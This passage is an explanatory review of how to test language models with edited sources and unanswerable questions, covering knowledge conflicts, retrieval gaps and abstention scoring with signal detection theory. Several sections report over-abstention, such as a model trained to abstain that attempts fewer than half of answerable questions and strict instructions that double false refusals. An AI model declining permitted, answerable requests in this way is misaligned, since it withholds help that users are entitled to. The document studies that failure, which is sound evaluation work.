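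The measure can also count a correct program as a return to the old solution, because a program that passes the original tests may also solve the edited problem. One problem asks for the number of segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of "non-space characters". Successive edits replaced "characters" with "graphemes", then "phonemes", then "morphemes". All six models still split the text at the spaces, which Ismailov and Asanova treat as a full return to the old solution. But a grapheme is roughly one written character, so splitting at the spaces still gives the right count. With "phonemes", which are units of sound, it is unclear what a correct program would do. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some edited problems may have remained compatible with the original tests, and recommend grading against the edited task in future.

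Suppose a tester also has tests for the changed problems, and 54 of 100 programs fail the original tests after a key word changes. If 35 of those 54 pass the new tests, the model adapted correctly in 35% of cases, and the other 19 programs are wrong for both versions. Of the 46 that pass the original tests, those that fail the new ones have kept the old solution. A pass on both sets suggests that the edit did not change the required output, at least for the inputs tested, and the tester should check that problem again.

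Tests are harder to write for edited descriptions than for edited code, because someone must first solve the new problem correctly. In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from a correct solution instead. They changed one element of it, wrote a new description to match, and ran the changed solution against rewritten tests. Four programmers judged 91% of the edited problems in a simple benchmark and 79% in a harder one to be about as difficult as the originals. If models fail more often on the edited problems, added difficulty is therefore less likely to be the only reason.

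They also wanted to tell a model that repeats the old solution from one that merely fails. Their index multiplies two numbers:

index = similarity to the old solution × (1 − accuracy on edited problems / accuracy on originals).

A model that solves 80% of the original problems and 60% of the edited ones, with an average similarity of 0.6, has an index of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. On the simple benchmark, the index fell from 0.072 for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to zero for the largest (32 billion parameters). It stayed well above zero on the harder benchmark. Further training on example solutions improved accuracy on the original problems but could raise the index substantially.

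The index is only indirect evidence of repetition. Since the edit changes one element, both a correct new program and a broken attempt at one would also look much like the old program. Running each program against both sets of tests would show more directly which problem it solves.

### Edits that contradict what the model remembers

A model is unlikely to have seen the tenant's lease in training, so anything it learned about notice periods is general. But if the tester changes the director's name in a passage about a famous film, the model may well have learned the original name. Researchers call this a conflict between context and parametric knowledge, meaning the knowledge stored in a model's parameters.

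Early studies seemed to disagree on how often models follow a source that contradicts the answer they remember. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts work by Longpre and colleagues, whose models kept the remembered answer about 47% of the time, with work by Xie and colleagues, whose models followed the source about 96% of the time. Longpre and colleagues had swapped a name in an existing passage, leaving other details that fitted the original name. Xie and colleagues had used newly written passages that supported the false answer throughout. This difference may explain the gap, though Jeripity Venkata did not test it directly. If it does, changing a single fact has a drawback, because the rest of the passage may still point to the old answer.

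His own experiments used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and similar works. He paired each question with an invented sentence that gave a wrong answer. When the sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model had already answered earlier in the conversation and then saw the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. They fell furthest for well-known subjects, to about 71% in both models.

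Instructions had an even larger effect. On 100 of the questions, all five models in the study followed the sentence almost every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time, Claude 8% and DeepSeek V3 71%. The models often didn't know the answer without a document (GPT-5.5 got 62% right), but lack of knowledge doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer so easily. In one version of the experiment, it did so about 98% of the time, both for questions it had got right and for those it had got wrong.

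In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found that small changes in wording can matter as much. They gave 31 open models prompts stating, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. In Qwen3-14B, switching from a plain question to an unfinished sentence that began "Of course" changed the rate of remembered answers by 95 percentage points. Placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate of "London"-type answers from 29% to 93% in one older model, but lowered it in many newer ones. A directional test with only one wording may therefore measure the effect of the wording more than the model's behavior, so it needs several wordings and repeats, as an invariance test does.

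A model that fails on an edited source hasn't necessarily recited the original fact. Tighidet and colleagues gave nine models both real Wikipedia passages and versions with every name and number replaced. On questions that required some reasoning and whose answers had changed, all nine scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on the invented versions, but only 1.0 to 3.2% of their wrong answers matched the original fact. Familiar names seem to help a model work through a passage in some way other than supplying the answer. In the models for which they report the comparison, accuracy was lowest when about half of the names and numbers had been replaced, because a mixture of real and invented facts creates conflicts that a fully invented passage avoids.

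The size of the drop can also mislead. Across all the questions, Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.4 points but was right on 77% of the invented versions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.4 points and was right on 92%.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found that models followed the passage less reliably than in Jeripity Venkata's test, even when instructed to use only the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its beliefs in an implausible way than when it agreed with them. The questions usually required paraphrase or inference, whereas Jeripity Venkata's invented sentence stated the answer outright. When the task was just to copy a sentence from the passage, contradiction made little difference here too.

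They also found that a model judge can score such tests wrongly. In one example, the question was whether a toothache could be treated at home. The answer key was "Yes" because the passage said that most sudden tooth pain can be treated at home, and it recommended sandpaper and motor oil. A model repeated the passage's claims, but the judge, GPT-4o, marked its answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. A judge that relies on facts learned in training can thus reject an answer that correctly follows the edited passage. Where answers are short, as with "47 days", a program that looks for the edited value avoids this problem.

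### When to keep to the remembered fact

Whether a model should follow an edited source depends on what the source is and what the user wants. The lease sets the notice period, so "30 days" is a correct report of a lease that says 30, whatever the model remembers. An encyclopaedia passage is only evidence about the world, and may be out of date, mistaken or planted to mislead the model. The model's memory can be out of date too. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model trained before the 2026 World Cup final, which would remember Argentina as champions and should accept a source reporting that Spain had beaten them.

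*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 203 questions comparing medical treatments, together with reports of the relevant clinical trials. It replaced the real treatment with a made-up word, another medicine, a household object or a toxic substance. The models mostly gave the same answers as they had for the real treatment. Even with a prompt that urged scepticism, the replacements raised the share of "uncertain" answers by an average of less than 13 percentage points in every model.

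Those answers were correct readings of the source, since the trial results had not changed. But someone who asks whether a treatment works wants to know about the treatment, and a doctor given a trial report in which heroin improved patients' health would question the report. The models could answer more cautiously when they had no trial reports, so they did not simply lack the relevant knowledge.

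It is most reasonable for a model to keep to a remembered fact when the user wants the truth, the fact is unlikely to have changed since training, and the source contradicting it has a doubtful origin. Current models do not reliably do this even when told to. When Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with one that contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% with one that contradicted it plausibly.

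The most useful response often gives both facts and points out that they conflict, so a scoring rule should allow for that. After the tenant changes the lease to 30 days, the answer "The lease says 30 days, although 60 is more usual" is correct, even though a program searching for the old number would find it.

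## Writing questions the source cannot answer

A directional test replaces one fact with another, so the edited lease still contains an answer. If the tenant deletes the notice clause instead, the lease no longer contains one, and the model should abstain. The tenant can also make an unanswerable-question probe by leaving the lease unchanged and asking about something it never covered, such as the deposit. Either probe is fair only if the answer is really missing, which can be hard to ensure.

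### Six kinds of unanswerable question

| Kind | Question about the lease | Why it has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact absent from the source | "How much is the deposit?" | The lease does not mention a deposit. |
| Missing premise | "If I give notice today, when can I leave?" | The lease gives 60 days, but nothing in the prompt gives today's date. |
| False premise | "Who maintains the garage?" | The lease does not mention a garage. |
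| No correct option offered | "Is the notice period 14, 30 or 90 days?" | It is 60 days. |
| Unclear intent | "When does it start?" | "It" could mean the tenancy or the notice period. |
| Answer unknown to anyone | "Will the landlord sell the flat within five years?" | Nobody knows yet. |

The best response depends on the kind of question. If the intent is unclear, the model should ask what the tenant means. If the right option is missing, it should decline to choose but can still report that the lease says 60 days. A tester who accepts only "I don't know" would mark both responses wrong.

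Faulty questions are common. *ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier estimates that about a quarter of naturally occurring questions contain a false assumption and more than half are ambiguous. One of its examples is a question about the career of "Clay Matthews", a name shared by two American football players. Another is a question about where in Liverpool John Lennon died, although he died in New York.

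Test sets often concentrate on one or two kinds of unanswerable question. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) describes Abstain-QA, which contains multiple-choice questions with no correct option, and SelfAware, which contains questions that are speculative, subjective or lack a scientific consensus. A model's score on one of these sets may be a poor guide to how it handles a question about a deposit.

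A question that has an answer but is too hard for the model does not belong in the table. If the lease raises the rent by a complicated formula, the rent in year 17 has a definite value even if the model can't calculate it. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to give one label to questions with no determinate answer and another to questions beyond their own abilities. They scored each label out of 100, deducting marks for missed cases and for incorrect uses. On questions that depended on knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for recognising questions with no determinate answer and 29.0 for recognising questions beyond its abilities.

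On mathematics the order was reversed, with scores of 57.6 and 70.7, and GPT-5 mini scored 60.2 and 89.5. However, the answerable maths problems came from olympiads, while the unanswerable ones were easier problems with a condition removed. A model could therefore score well by attributing failure to its own limits whenever a problem looked hard and to a flaw in the question whenever it looked easy.

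### The source, the search results and the model's memory

A housing authority's entire rulebook, unlike the tenant's two-page lease, may not fit into a prompt. So many services run a search first and give the model only the passages that seem most relevant, which is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The rulebook may therefore contain an answer that is missing from the passages the model received.

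Suppose the rulebook limits deposits to one month's rent, but the search returns five passages about repairs. The model should abstain because it has nothing to base an answer on, but the service has still failed because the search missed the rule. If the rulebook has no rule on deposits, abstention is right for the whole service too. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to record the passages as well as the final answer.

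A model may answer from memory even when neither the source nor the search supplies the answer. In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) give the example of a model that was asked which Apollo mission lasted 12 days, 13 hours and 51 minutes. It received five entries about other space missions and facts, none of which gave the answer, but it correctly replied "Apollo 17". They count this as a failure to abstain and grade the accuracy of such answers separately.

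That may seem harsh for a question about space history, but the main concern was chatbots that explain government policy, where nobody knows how much the model's memory covers or how much of it is out of date. If a model is told to answer only from the source, a question is unanswerable when the source has no answer, even if the model could answer it from memory. The same question could be answerable for a model that may also use its memory.

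### How easily the gap is spotted

The simplest way to make a question unanswerable is to delete everything except the question. Majmudar and Filatova describe how Kirichenko and colleagues did this to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems told as short stories, to create GSM8K-Abstain. Without the story, only a question like "How much does she earn in a week?" would be left, and a person would see at once that it can't be answered.

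Models seem to detect missing context less reliably than people do, at least when the question makes sense without it. Foo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 331 questions about Singapore's immigration, pension, health insurance and driving rules. When it received no passages and could answer from memory, it abstained on only 1.8% of the questions, and only 24% of the answers it gave were at least partly correct. When it received related but insufficient passages, its abstention rate was 27–40% under the same basic instructions. One possible reason is that a question by itself looks like a general knowledge question, and adding a document that doesn't answer it makes it clearer that information is missing.

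#### Cutting one step

Ouyang (2025), in *TreeCut*, used a program to write maths problems and then remove a single necessary step. In one of them, a burger costs $14, three scrambled eggs cost $4 less than two burgers, and a BLT sandwich costs $13 less than three scrambled eggs. The price of the sandwich follows in two steps:

3 × egg = 2 × 14 − 4 = 24, so an egg costs $8.

BLT = 3 × 8 − 13 = $11.

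If the sentence linking eggs to burgers is missing, the egg and the sandwich appear only in the last equation. An egg at $7 would make the sandwich $8, and an egg at $8 would make it $11. Both pairs of prices fit the remaining information. The program builds each problem as a tree, with exactly one chain of steps leading to the price in question, so removing any link in that chain always leaves the price undetermined.

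The gap is much harder to notice than a missing story because the problem still has plenty of numbers and looks complete. Ouyang told the models to answer "unknown" if the conditions were insufficient, and ran 100 problems at each setting.

| Steps to the answer | GPT-4o, false answers | GPT-4o, accuracy on answerable versions | o3-mini, false answers | o3-mini, accuracy on answerable versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
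| 2 | 14% | 99% | 42% | 100% |
| 4 | 19% | 94% | 23% | 100% |
| 6 | 45% | 85% | 18% | 100% |
| 8 | 61% | 84% | 23% | 100% |

o3-mini, an early reasoning model, solved every answerable version, so difficulty with arithmetic can't explain its results. Ouyang checked 20 of its false answers to the shortest problems and found that in all of them the model had assumed that a dish costs the same at different restaurants. In one case, it used this assumption to calculate that a lasagne cost $11 at one restaurant, although the problem gave a price of $6 at the other.

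The position of the cut also mattered. In eight-step problems, GPT-4o gave false answers more than 60% of the time when the cut was around the middle of the chain, but less than half the time when it was near either end. Both models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are out of date, but being able to set the chain's length and the cut's position is still useful for testing newer models.

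#### Near-miss questions

Real documents aren't structured as trees, so Peng and colleagues used a language model to write questions that were related to a document's topic but couldn't be answered from it. They started with 2,000 news articles from 2024. The model listed an article's main claims, a program hid about a third of them at a time, and the model guessed what was hidden. After several rounds, the model discarded guesses that the article supported and turned the rest into questions. A final filter removed questions that could be answered from the article.

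One article reported that the American football player Justin Jefferson had recovered from an injury. The question written from it was how his catching ability had influenced his team's decision to draft him in 2020 "despite his lack of speed". The article did not discuss the draft. The question also contains an assumption about his speed, so it arguably belongs to two of the six kinds.

To check that the questions stayed close to their articles, Peng and colleagues gave them to five search programs. The programs ranked the article behind the question first out of 2,000 for 46–56% of the questions, depending on the program. A real service faces the same situation when its search finds a document that looks right but doesn't contain the answer.

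People also checked 216 of the questions, about half of which were meant to be answerable, and found that 94.9% had the right label. The 11 wrong labels matter when comparing two very good models. A model that handled every question correctly would lose about five points because of them, and the difference between 94% and 96% could come entirely from wrong labels.

Some of the unanswerable questions may be easy to spot without understanding the document. The filter prompt checked whether a question mentioned people, places or organisations absent from the document. If a question passed because it contained a new name, a model can identify it as unanswerable by noticing that the name is missing from the document. The deposit question is harder in this respect because it introduces no new name. The model that wrote the questions was also told to make the unanswerable ones "intentionally confusing"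 and the answerable ones clear, so a difference in style could reveal which questions are unanswerable.

With a basic prompt, Llama 3.3 70B indicated that there was no answer for 71% of the unanswerable questions, and GPT-3.5 did so for 14%. A prompt to reason step by step raised these figures to 92% and 61%. Peng and colleagues discuss this increase as an effect of reasoning, but the new prompt also told the model to state when a question could not be answered. The basic prompt lacked that instruction, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from each change.

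#### Removing one fact and keeping the rest

Foo and colleagues used a model to break policy documents into a collection of single facts and write one question and answer for each. They then dropped questions that were too similar to others. To test a question, they removed its entry from the collection and left everything else in place. If the entry on the length of a visa is missing, for example, the model being tested may still receive entries on who needs one and how to apply.

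This produces a realistic gap surrounded by true and relevant information, but it works only if each fact appears once. The similarity filters make duplicates less likely but can't rule them out, because two differently worded entries can imply the same answer.

| Material given to GPT-4o | Abstained, basic instructions | Abstained, strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All remaining entries | 26.6% | 49.2% |
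| Five most similar entries | 40.2% | 60.7% |

The strict instructions were to use only the material and to abstain if the information was missing. They helped, but GPT-4o still answered at least 39% of the questions. It also abstained less when it received all the remaining entries. A long text may make it harder to tell that something is missing, or it may contain more facts that resemble an answer.

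#### Inventing the documents

None of these methods reliably stops a model from answering from memory. Singapore's visa rules, for example, are public, so a model may have learned them. For *RepLiQA* (2024), Monteiro, Noël and colleagues hired people to write nearly 18,000 documents about imaginary people, places and events. One reports a ransomware attack on "Greenfield University" that never happened, so a model can't have learned about it from the news.

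The people who wrote the questions saw only an automatic summary of each document. Other people then looked for the answers in the full text and marked a question as unanswerable if they found none. About 20% of the questions were marked unanswerable. Because the writers didn't know which questions these would be, they had less opportunity to give them a distinctive style. The writers were also in a similar position to a tenant who knows roughly what a lease is about but hasn't read it closely.

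Monteiro and colleagues checked whether the documents were new by asking some models the answerable questions without the documents, and the models did badly. Removing the documents made little difference on TriviaQA, an older test with documents from Wikipedia and the web, so a model could do well on it without reading them. All the models in this part of the study also abstained on the unanswerable questions more often with a document than without one, as GPT-4o did with the policy questions.

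The protection weakens once the documents are public. Monteiro and colleagues released them in five parts to delay this, with the last part due in June 2025. Models developed since then may have been trained on all of them, so a tester today would need to repeat the check without documents or have new documents written.

### Measuring what a deletion removes

A tester who deletes a sentence from a real document needs to know whether the question can still be answered. If a lease states the notice period twice, deleting one mention leaves a question about it answerable. Majmudar and Filatova's *Question Damage Score* estimates how many questions lose information needed to answer them when one item is deleted.

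They applied it to puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver works out the rules from them and translates new phrases. The organisers design the puzzles so that solvers don't need to know the language beforehand.

Here is a toy puzzle in an invented language:

1. *tolo mira*: dogs sleep
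2. *sibu mira*: cats sleep
3. *tolo keda*: dogs eat
4. *sibu luno*: cats sing

The puzzle also includes the clue that *pana* means "birds". The solver has to translate "cats eat" (*sibu keda*), "birds eat" (*pana keda*) and "birds sleep" (*pana mira*).

The calculation begins with a *coverage matrix*, a table with a 1 wherever an example contains a word and a 0 elsewhere. The table here includes only the invented words, to keep it short.

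| Word | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *tolo* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| *sibu* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| *mira* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *keda* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *luno* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A word with a total of 1 disappears from the examples if its only example goes. The base damage score D(j) counts such words in example j. It is 1 for examples 3 and 4, and 0 for the other two. But losing a word only matters if a question needs it, so the Question Damage Score is

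D_Q(j) = the number of questions that need at least one word found only in example j.

A question "needs" a word if the word appears in the question or its official answer. Two questions need *keda*, so D_Q(3) = 2. None needs *luno*, so D_Q(4) = 0, and examples 1 and 2 also score 0. A targeted deletion removes the highest-scoring example, which is example 3. The solver then cannot translate "eat", but can still translate "birds sleep".

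A puzzle is *fragile* if at least one example has a score above zero, and *robust* if none does. The toy puzzle is fragile. Comparing puzzles by the size of their scores is unfair, because a puzzle with more questions can have more of them damaged.

#### Results on 53 puzzles

Majmudar and Filatova analysed 53 puzzles and found that 46 were fragile. They made two variants of each puzzle, one with a random example deleted and one with a targeted deletion. They gave the originals and variants to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told the models to use only the material in the puzzle and to write "N/A" for any question that could not be answered from it.

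The models rarely abstained. Not counting puzzles on which a model had already abstained in the original version, GPT-5.4 had 0 abstentions attributable to a deletion, Gemini had 2 and Claude had 21, out of 106 variants each. Both of Gemini's abstentions followed targeted deletions, while 10 of Claude's followed random deletions and 11 followed targeted ones.

If Claude had been responding to missing information, it should have abstained more often after targeted deletions than after random ones. Random deletions can also remove something essential, which weakens the contrast. Gemini, given the answer key, judged 20 of the random variants and 34 of the targeted ones unsolvable. Even so, Claude's abstentions split 10 to 11 between the two kinds of deletion, which is little evidence that it was abstaining on the right questions.

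On 21 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a variant it had judged unsolvable as on the original. On seven of these, it scored higher on the variant. On the Cherokee puzzle, for example, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90 after the targeted deletion.

These 21 cases vary greatly in strength as evidence. On one puzzle Gemini scored zero every time, so the tie is uninformative. In other ties, the model may have scored only on questions that the deletion left intact and missed the damaged ones both before and after. The seven improvements may be partly chance, because each model saw each version only once. On the Ulwa puzzle, Gemini's score fell from 1.00 to 0.60 after a deletion it had judged harmless, which suggests that large changes can occur for other reasons.

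In the five most convincing cases, Gemini answered every question correctly on a variant it had judged unsolvable. The languages were Estonian, Welsh, Swedish, Old English and Ilokano. If the deletions did remove necessary information, Gemini must have got it elsewhere, most likely from what it had already learned about these languages. It may also have seen the puzzles themselves, which are online. With all the examples deleted, Gemini still got 27% of the answers right on average, and the other two models got 15% and 17%.

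#### Where the score goes wrong

The score matches whole words, so it can count an answer as lost when a solver could recover it. In the Permyak puzzle, *k'erkulan'* means "towards the house" and *k'erkuezlis'* means "from the houses". They are different words but share the stem for "house", so deleting one leaves the stem in the other. Majmudar and Filatova call whole-word matching a conservative lower bound on the damage, but this example shows that it can also overstate the damage. They acknowledge elsewhere that some fragile puzzles may be recoverable, and claim only that the puzzles are unsolvable by whole-word reasoning.

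The paper's main illustration has a related problem. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, the deleted example is the only one containing *hoti* ("is"), which two questions need. But one of those questions asks for a translation of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*, so the word is still in the prompt. A solver who has worked out "king", "village's" and "god" could reasonably guess that *hoti* means "is" and use it in the other question. Gemini got seven of the eight questions right both before and after the deletion, so it must have answered at least one of the two *hoti* questions correctly without the example.

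The score can also miss real damage. Suppose only one example in a puzzle showed where the adjective goes, and all its words also appeared in other examples. Deleting it would remove the only evidence for the rule, but the score would be zero because every word would still appear in the puzzle.

The judges' verdicts give a rough idea of how often the score may be wrong. Of the 46 fragile puzzles, Gemini judged 33 unsolvable after the targeted deletion, Claude 28 and GPT-5.4 23. Some of these disagreements may be the judges' own mistakes, but the disagreements leave a good deal of doubt about which variants should have been answered with an abstention.

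Majmudar and Filatova also counted abstentions by puzzle, although a deletion often makes only one or two of a puzzle's questions unanswerable. The ideal response would be "N/A" for those questions and translations for the rest. A count by puzzle can't show whether the model put "N/A" in the right place, and it includes puzzles for which the model produced no output. The counts are therefore reasonable evidence that the models seldom abstained, but weaker evidence about whether they recognised which answers were missing.

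### Checking that the answer is really missing

The most direct check is to fill the gap in two different ways. The tenant can add "The deposit is $1,000" to one copy of the lease and "The deposit is $2,000" to another. If both copies are consistent and give different answers, the original lease does not determine the deposit. But if one addition contradicts another clause, such as "The tenant has paid $3,400, comprising the first month's rent and the deposit", the original lease already determines the answer. Subtracting the $1,400 rent from $3,400 gives a deposit of $2,000.

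The tester has to read the whole lease rather than just search for the missing word, because the lease could call the deposit a "security payment" or give it in a schedule at the end. The tester also has to read the rest of the prompt, including the other questions, because the missing information may remain there, as *hoti* did in the Pali puzzle. For false-premise questions, "The lease does not mention a garage" is a safer expected answer than "There is no garage", because the property could still have one.

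It helps if someone other than the question's author looks for the answer. Peng and colleagues had two people label each question separately and two more settle the disagreements. These checkers should also decide which assumptions are reasonable. Most people would accept that a month's rent in the lease means a calendar month, but not that two restaurants charge the same for lasagne. If the checkers can't agree whether an assumption is fair, the tester should drop the question or accept an answer that states the assumption.

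The tester can then put the missing fact back and ask the same question. The two versions form *paired items*, which differ only in whether the answer is available. If the model also fails on the complete version, its failure on the incomplete one may have a cause other than overlooking the missing fact.

The tester can run two further checks without the source. The first is to ask the model the questions. If it answers one correctly, it can draw on memory, so that probe tests whether it follows the instruction to use only the source. The second is to ask a model to guess, from the questions alone, which ones have no answer. If its guesses are much better than chance, the wording reveals which questions are unanswerable, and a model could pass the probes without reading the source.

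## Scoring whether a model notices missing information

Suppose the tenant collects 100 leases that state the deposit and makes a copy of each with the deposit clause deleted. If the tenant scores only the incomplete copies, a model that always replies "The lease does not say" gets 100%, even though it would be wrong on all 100 originals.

Real models can also raise their scores by declining more often. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models questions about the video game Minecraft, some about features newer than any document the models could search. Trust-Align 3B, a small model that its developers had trained to abstain, acknowledged lacking the answer for 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. However, it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

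### Five outcomes for paired items

With paired items, every response falls into one of five groups. The table shows made-up results for another model on the tenant's 200 leases.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit stated | 70 | 10 | 20 (false abstentions) |
| Deposit deleted | Not possible | 40 (false answers) | 60 |

The usual measures all come from these counts.

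| Measure | Definition | This model | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | Share of unanswerable versions on which the model abstains | 60% | 100% |
| False answer rate | Share of unanswerable versions that get a definite answer | 40% | 0% |
| False abstention rate | Share of answerable versions on which the model abstains | 20% | 100% |
| Abstention precision | Share of all abstentions that fall on unanswerable versions | 75% | 50% |
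| Paired shift | Abstention recall minus false abstention rate | 40 points | 0 points |

Precision depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. Half of the tenant's questions are unanswerable, so even a model that abstains at random has a precision of about 50%. If only one question in ten were unanswerable, this model's precision would fall from 75% to 25% with no change in its behaviour.

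Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. Both models in the table have an F1 of 0.67, so the score does not distinguish the useful model from the useless one, while the paired shift separates them clearly.

The paired shift doesn't measure whether the answers are right. A model that gave the wrong deposit for every complete lease could still have a shift of 40 points. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) therefore multiplies the shift by the accuracy on answerable versions and sets negative results to zero. The model in the table would get 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The questions in *TRAPSBench* are about simulated videos, and the unanswerable version might hide the outcome behind a wall. With a prompt that didn't mention abstention, the best of 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored only 0.292. It abstained on about 49% of the unanswerable versions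 and 1.5% of the answerable ones.

A stricter measure, *paired accuracy*, counts the pairs in which the model handles both versions correctly. It can't be worked out from the totals in the first table, because the model could have got anywhere from 30 to 60 pairs right. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks such as booking flights. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

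Papers also use the same name for different measures. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention recall as in the table above. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also counts wrong answers to answerable questions in the denominator, which gives the example model a recall of 60/(60 + 40 + 10), or about 55%. If the model corrected its ten wrong deposits, this recall would rise to 60% even though it abstained on the same leases.

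### Eight models on Arctic science

To build the ArcticAbstain benchmark, Wilcox and colleagues used a language model to write 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers about the Arctic. Each question had two versions. One offered the correct answer, three wrong answers and the option "I abstain from answering". The other replaced the correct answer with a fourth wrong one. Eight models, all set to high reasoning effort, answered each version three times, for a planned 582 responses per model per version.

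| Model | Abstained, answer present | Abstained, answer absent | Shift in points (95% interval) | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 (5.7 to 16.6) | 0.0011 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 (5.7 to 16.1) | 0.0008 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 (0.9 to 11.6) | 0.187 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 (0.6 to 7.4) | 0.187 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 (−0.1 to 5.4) | 0.198 |
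| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 (−1.7 to 6.9) | 0.331 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 (0.3 to 4.0) | 0.198 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 (0.3 to 3.3) | 0.198 |

When the correct answer was among the options, abstention rates ranged from 0.0% to 63.0% across models. Removing the answer raised the rate by only 5.05 points on average. Abstention therefore depended much more on the model than on whether a correct option was available.

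The last column gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the edit had no effect. If eight independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 34%. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by eight, the next smallest by seven and so on, and raising any result that is lower than the one before it to match. Only the p-values for Astra and Fable 5.1 stayed below the usual limit of 0.05. The other six models may still have responded to the missing answer, since all of their rates rose, but the evidence for each one is weak.

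The summary scores in the same study are easy to misread. Astra had the highest F1, 0.618, but a model that always abstained would have scored 0.667 by the same formula. Such a model would also have been right on half of the items, since half had no correct answer. Of the eight models tested, only Astra did better, at 54.1%.

### Noticing a gap and being willing to decline

A model that hardly ever declines will have a small paired shift even if it distinguishes the two versions well. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study perception, provides separate measures of how well a model tells the versions apart and how willing it is to decline.

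The theory treats each question as producing some amount of evidence that the answer is missing. The model abstains if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Across many questions, the evidence follows one bell curve for answerable versions and another for unanswerable versions, which should be centred higher. The distance between the centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). The *criterion*, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the centres.

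If H is the abstention rate on unanswerable versions and F the rate on answerable ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the model abstains equally often on both versions. A positive c means it leans towards answering.

The model with the 100 pairs of leases has a d′ of about 1.1. Moving only its threshold would produce very different abstention rates.

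| Threshold | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained, answerable | Paired shift | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 46% | 38 points | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| As tested | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| High | 10% | 0.9% | 9 points | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Liu and colleagues moved the threshold of real agents by changing their instructions. They told Claude Opus 4.7 to check each request carefully and to refuse or ask for clarification if any check failed. Its c fell from 0.01 to −0.65, but its d′ hardly changed (1.73 to 1.77). It correctly declined more tasks, but false abstentions rose from 18.8% to 40.7%, and its paired accuracy dropped from 59.1% to 51.2%. The same instructions helped Gemini 3 Flash, which had leaned strongly towards acting. Its paired accuracy rose from 40.1% to 62.9%, partly because its d′ increased from 1.49 to 1.90.

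For the Arctic questions, Astra's rates give a d′ of about 0.3 and Sol's give about 0.8. The paired shifts rank them the other way, with 11.1 points for Astra and 1.9 for Sol. Fable 5.1 also has a d′ of about 0.3, so the two models with the clearest statistical evidence of a change, Astra and Fable 5.1, do not have the highest d′.

But Sol's d′ of 0.8 rests on roughly one abstention in 582 responses with the answer present. It also needs an adjustment, because z is infinite when a rate is 0% or 100%. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) adds 0.5 to the number of positive responses and 1 to the total, and Sol's d′ uses the same adjustment. It would be 0.6 if Sol had abstained twice instead of once, and 1.1 if Sol had never abstained. Sol's 12 or so abstentions with the answer absent could also come from as few as four questions, since each question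 ran three times.

The formulas also assume that the two bell curves have the same width, and two abstention rates are not enough to check this. The assumption matters for Sol because its d′ depends on the far ends of the curves, where a small difference in width has a large effect. So these results are not good evidence that Sol notices missing answers better than Astra. They show only that the paired shifts can't determine which model is better at it.

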